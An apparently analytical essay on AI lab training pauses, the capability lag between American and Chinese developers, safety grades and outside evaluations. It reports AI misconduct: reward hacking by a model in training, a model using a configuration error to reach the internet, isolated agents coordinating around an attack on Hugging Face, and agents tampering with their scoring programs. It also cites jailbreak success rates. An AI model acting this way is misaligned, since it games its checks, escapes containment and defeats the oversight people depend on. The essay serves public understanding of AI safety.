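Anthropic was slow to tell its rivals what it was doing. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then Anthropic had probably paused some of its own training. It may have meant that it did not need as broad a pause as OpenAI, but a rival reading the statement would have concluded that Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

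Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year without telling the public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started exploiting flaws in its reward system. In April it froze changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt them, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. These decisions suggest that a company will sometimes slow down for its own reasons even when it gets no public credit. They aren't evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, because rivals didn't know about them.

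### Did any rival speed up?

Nobody has shown that a competitor sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic paused, but this is only limited reassurance. Outsiders rarely know when a company starts a large training run, and companies already working at full speed have little room to go faster. A competitor could also benefit from another company's pause just by keeping to its own schedule.

The pauses had drawbacks for OpenAI. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could spend that computing power on improving its models. But OpenAI was also short of computing power for its customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September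 the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because so many people were using Astra. For such a company, a training pause may be a smaller setback than it looks, because it can free some machines for paying users.

By then Altman was telling employees that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside. A few days later he said that shifting the focus to safety would have drawbacks but be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He had not given up on restraint after the summer's pauses, but he was now seeking a joint arrangement.

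### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The immediate cause was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September, five days before it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The pause had looked like a response to bad publicity because *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report carried by KQED, said the decision came just hours after that disclosure.

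OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, with no internet access for frontier training.

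Anthropic did not announce a matching pause in those eleven days. It had no new incident of the same kind to explain, which is further evidence that the similar pauses in August came more from shared problems than from imitation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, had already told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

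### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a better test of restraint, because no incident forced it. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights, the files a thief would need to copy them. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

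The delay applies to pretraining, although some news reports described it as a pause in releasing models, so Anthropic could still improve or sell models it had already pretrained. One reader quoted on StanislavKrym's page asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the company's original schedule and how it uses its computing power. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

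Anthropic also had the money to wait. Less than two weeks earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions.

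On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that they described OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI was offering to slow down under a common rule rather than match Anthropic's delay. In early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would match the delay or take advantage of it.

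### Why short pauses say little about long ones

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, while no company is known to have rushed to exploit a training pause. This is largely because the Pentagon was looking for a replacement. It knew what it needed, had money to spend and could approach several companies that already had suitable models. When a developer pauses training, its customers can keep using the models it has already released, so they have no reason to look elsewhere until a rival offers something noticeably better.

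A pause of a few weeks rarely gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, which keeps working at the same speed. A two-week pause would use up about 15% of the lead, a six-week pause about half, and a three-month pause all of it. A year-long pause would put the competitor nine months ahead. Customers, investors and ambitious researchers might accept a two-week pause without much thought but leave during a year-long one.

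Long pauses could also bring responses that short ones can't. A rival needs months to build data centres, raise money and recruit staff, so it would gain little from exploiting a pause that will probably end before it is ready. If the company stopped for a year, the same investment could pay off. But governments also need time. They could hardly negotiate and verify a common rule during an eleven-day pause, but they might manage it in a year, especially if the pause convinced them that the danger was serious.

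The summer's pauses were also easier to match because OpenAI and Anthropic had found similar problems at about the same time. If a company paused because of a danger that only it had seen, or that its rivals did not believe in, those rivals would not have the same reason to pause. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to that situation. A model usually reaches customers months after its pretraining starts, so any effect of the delay on which company leads may not show in released models until well into 2027.

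## How far behind and how careful rival AI companies are

How much a company loses by pausing depends on how far its rivals lag behind. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking the follower's new model, finding the earliest date on which a leading model did at least as well, and counting the months in between. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks at GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored 51 on an index of hard tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 reached 51, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

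The result depends heavily on the tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, on nine sets of tasks. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model completes a task is

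p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 matched the ability of an OpenAI model released eight months earlier, but on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind. It scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, close to the best American model, but 44% on an unpublished test of rewriting code in other programming languages, where the best American model scored 78%. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so private tests are probably a better guide. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models lagging by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

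Epoch AI, a research group, tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates, shown here with CAISI's:

| Tests | Follower | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Best open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index | Best open-weight models | May 2026 | 4 months |
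| Five technical fields | DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Best open-weight models | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap seems to have widened since. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. The gap was 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and complex tasks, so the January and December gaps aren't comparable. On the newer tests, the gap still grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was about 3%, the smallest on record.

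OpenAI, the second company, was much closer to Anthropic. The best American score rose by 7 points in that same month or so, so the leader had recently been at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, and OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it was probably a month or two behind at most.

### What followers get from the leader

A follower eight months behind won't necessarily reach the leader's present level in eight months. MiniMax-M4 was 18 points behind, and in one month the best Chinese score had risen by 1 point while the best American score rose by 7. At that pace, reaching the present American score would take about a year and a half, though one month is too short a period to rely on.

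The measured lag also reflects help from the leader. Followers read its published methods, hire its staff and learn from its success what can be done. They can also train on its models' answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far this could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less computing power for training. But ideas also flow from small companies to large ones, and a follower that knows exactly what to do still needs months to train a model.

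Distillation probably helps followers more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it lets a developer reach a similar range of abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. The evidence is thin and comes from different kinds of saving, such as less data or smaller models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer.

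At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a threefold saving from distillation equals six months of progress, and a fivefold saving equals almost nine. Without a leader to learn from, a follower could fall behind its usual schedule by about as much as its entire measured lag behind the leader.

How much of this help disappears depends on who stops. If only Anthropic stopped, followers could still learn from OpenAI and Google. If all three stopped, followers could still train on the models already on sale, but would have no one to copy once they caught up. A leader's success also helps followers raise money, and nobody seems to have measured how much less they would raise without it. A company that stopped might also speed up its rivals by releasing staff, customers and chips to them.

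Leading AI companies can reduce copying without stopping development by restricting who uses their best models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of how careful the companies are is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. These are the grades by area for five of the nine:

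| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI, is the area most relevant to the replacement argument. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same poor grade in it. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance, information sharing and current harms.

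eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores behind the letters as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. It also warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which lowers the score of any company that is careful but secretive.

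*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) suggests that a single grade can also hide concerns about a company's conduct. The panel criticized Anthropic, its top-ranked company, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

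### Tests by outside evaluators

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's could be bypassed at low cost.

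In December the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these rates:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
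| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI, not Anthropic, did best, although the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Results also vary greatly between models from the same company. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will perform. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another test, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

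Differences in safeguards can also shrink when an attacker keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, about four times as high. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with Astra and 95% of the time with Neon, which is less than twice as often.

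Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards and weaker abilities. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and his estimate held up reasonably well. Ten weeks after he made it, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, whereas the best American models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

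A model that is months behind can still do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

### Incidents and who reports them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, also disclosed the most alarming known incidents of 2026, in which their own models carried out break-ins (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI's looks worse because about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages around the attack on Hugging Face, according to Faisal. Anthropic could partly blame an outside company's misconfigured test.

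This is some evidence that Anthropic was more careful that summer, but it can't support a ranking of the whole industry. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Anthropic found its own incidents only after that admission. A company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer incidents, and one that publishes little will report fewer of those it finds. xAI and DeepSeek had some of the lowest grades for information sharing, so a lack of reports from them is hardly reassuring. If the public punishes companies that report incidents, others will have a reason to stop looking for them.

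### Which safety practices spread

Anthropic's claim that a careful leader draws its rivals towards safer practices can be checked against what they adopted:

| Practice | Early adopters | How it spread | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | 11 more companies by March 2026 | Leading companies weakened their promises to pause |
| Dangerous-capability tests by outsiders before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 | Both agreed to US government testing in August 2024 | Still in use |
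| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Still in use |
| Permission to relax safeguards if a rival is careless | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic made it the general rule in February 2026 |

Written frameworks are the best evidence for a race to the top. Williams and Freund say they provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies adopted them partly because of Anthropic's example, but there were other causes. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

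Anthropic deserves less credit for outside testing. ARC Evals tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude, and OpenAI now ranks first in the index for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. OpenAI's biological safeguards followed Anthropic's by only two months, so OpenAI had probably begun preparing them before Anthropic announced anything.

AI companies had the most to lose by keeping their pledges to pause, and those pledges held up worst. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped them, some citing competitors. All four also moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety rules began to erode before governments had replaced them. Companies seem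 to copy documents and tests, which are a small burden, more readily than limits that could make them fall behind. Permission to relax safeguards spread as quickly as some of the safeguards did, so a leader's example can also lower standards.

### Which rivals are both close and less careful

OpenAI is close enough to replace Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't show that it is clearly less careful. Anthropic has the better overall grade and its incidents have been less serious, while OpenAI's newest model cheats less and its safeguards held up equally well in FAR.AI's tests. If OpenAI took over nearly all of Anthropic's work, a harm ratio only slightly above 1 would make it harmful for Anthropic to stop. None of these measures is precise enough to tell a ratio of 1.1 from one of 0.9, and none measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. OpenAI would have just as much difficulty showing that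 Anthropic is the less careful company that would fill the gap if OpenAI stopped.

The case against Google is somewhat stronger, because its models cheated more often and an older one had weak safeguards. But its newest models have improved and do better than most on hidden instructions. If Anthropic stopped and its work were split between OpenAI and Google, the average replacement might be a little less careful than Anthropic.

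xAI is the clearest example of a less careful American company, but it had no model in the top ten in December. It would matter most where a customer wants fewer limits, as the Pentagon did. Elsewhere, OpenAI and Google are better placed to take over Anthropic's work.

China has many more possible replacements. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The Chinese developers' open-weight models are easier to misuse because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI in the index, so American companies are not consistently rated as more careful than Chinese ones.

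If one American company stopped, the other two would still be ahead of every Chinese developer. The measured differences best support the argument when it is used against a long pause by all three American companies that does not include China. Even then, Chinese developers would need perhaps four to eight months to catch up, and longer if they kept improving more slowly than the Americans had.
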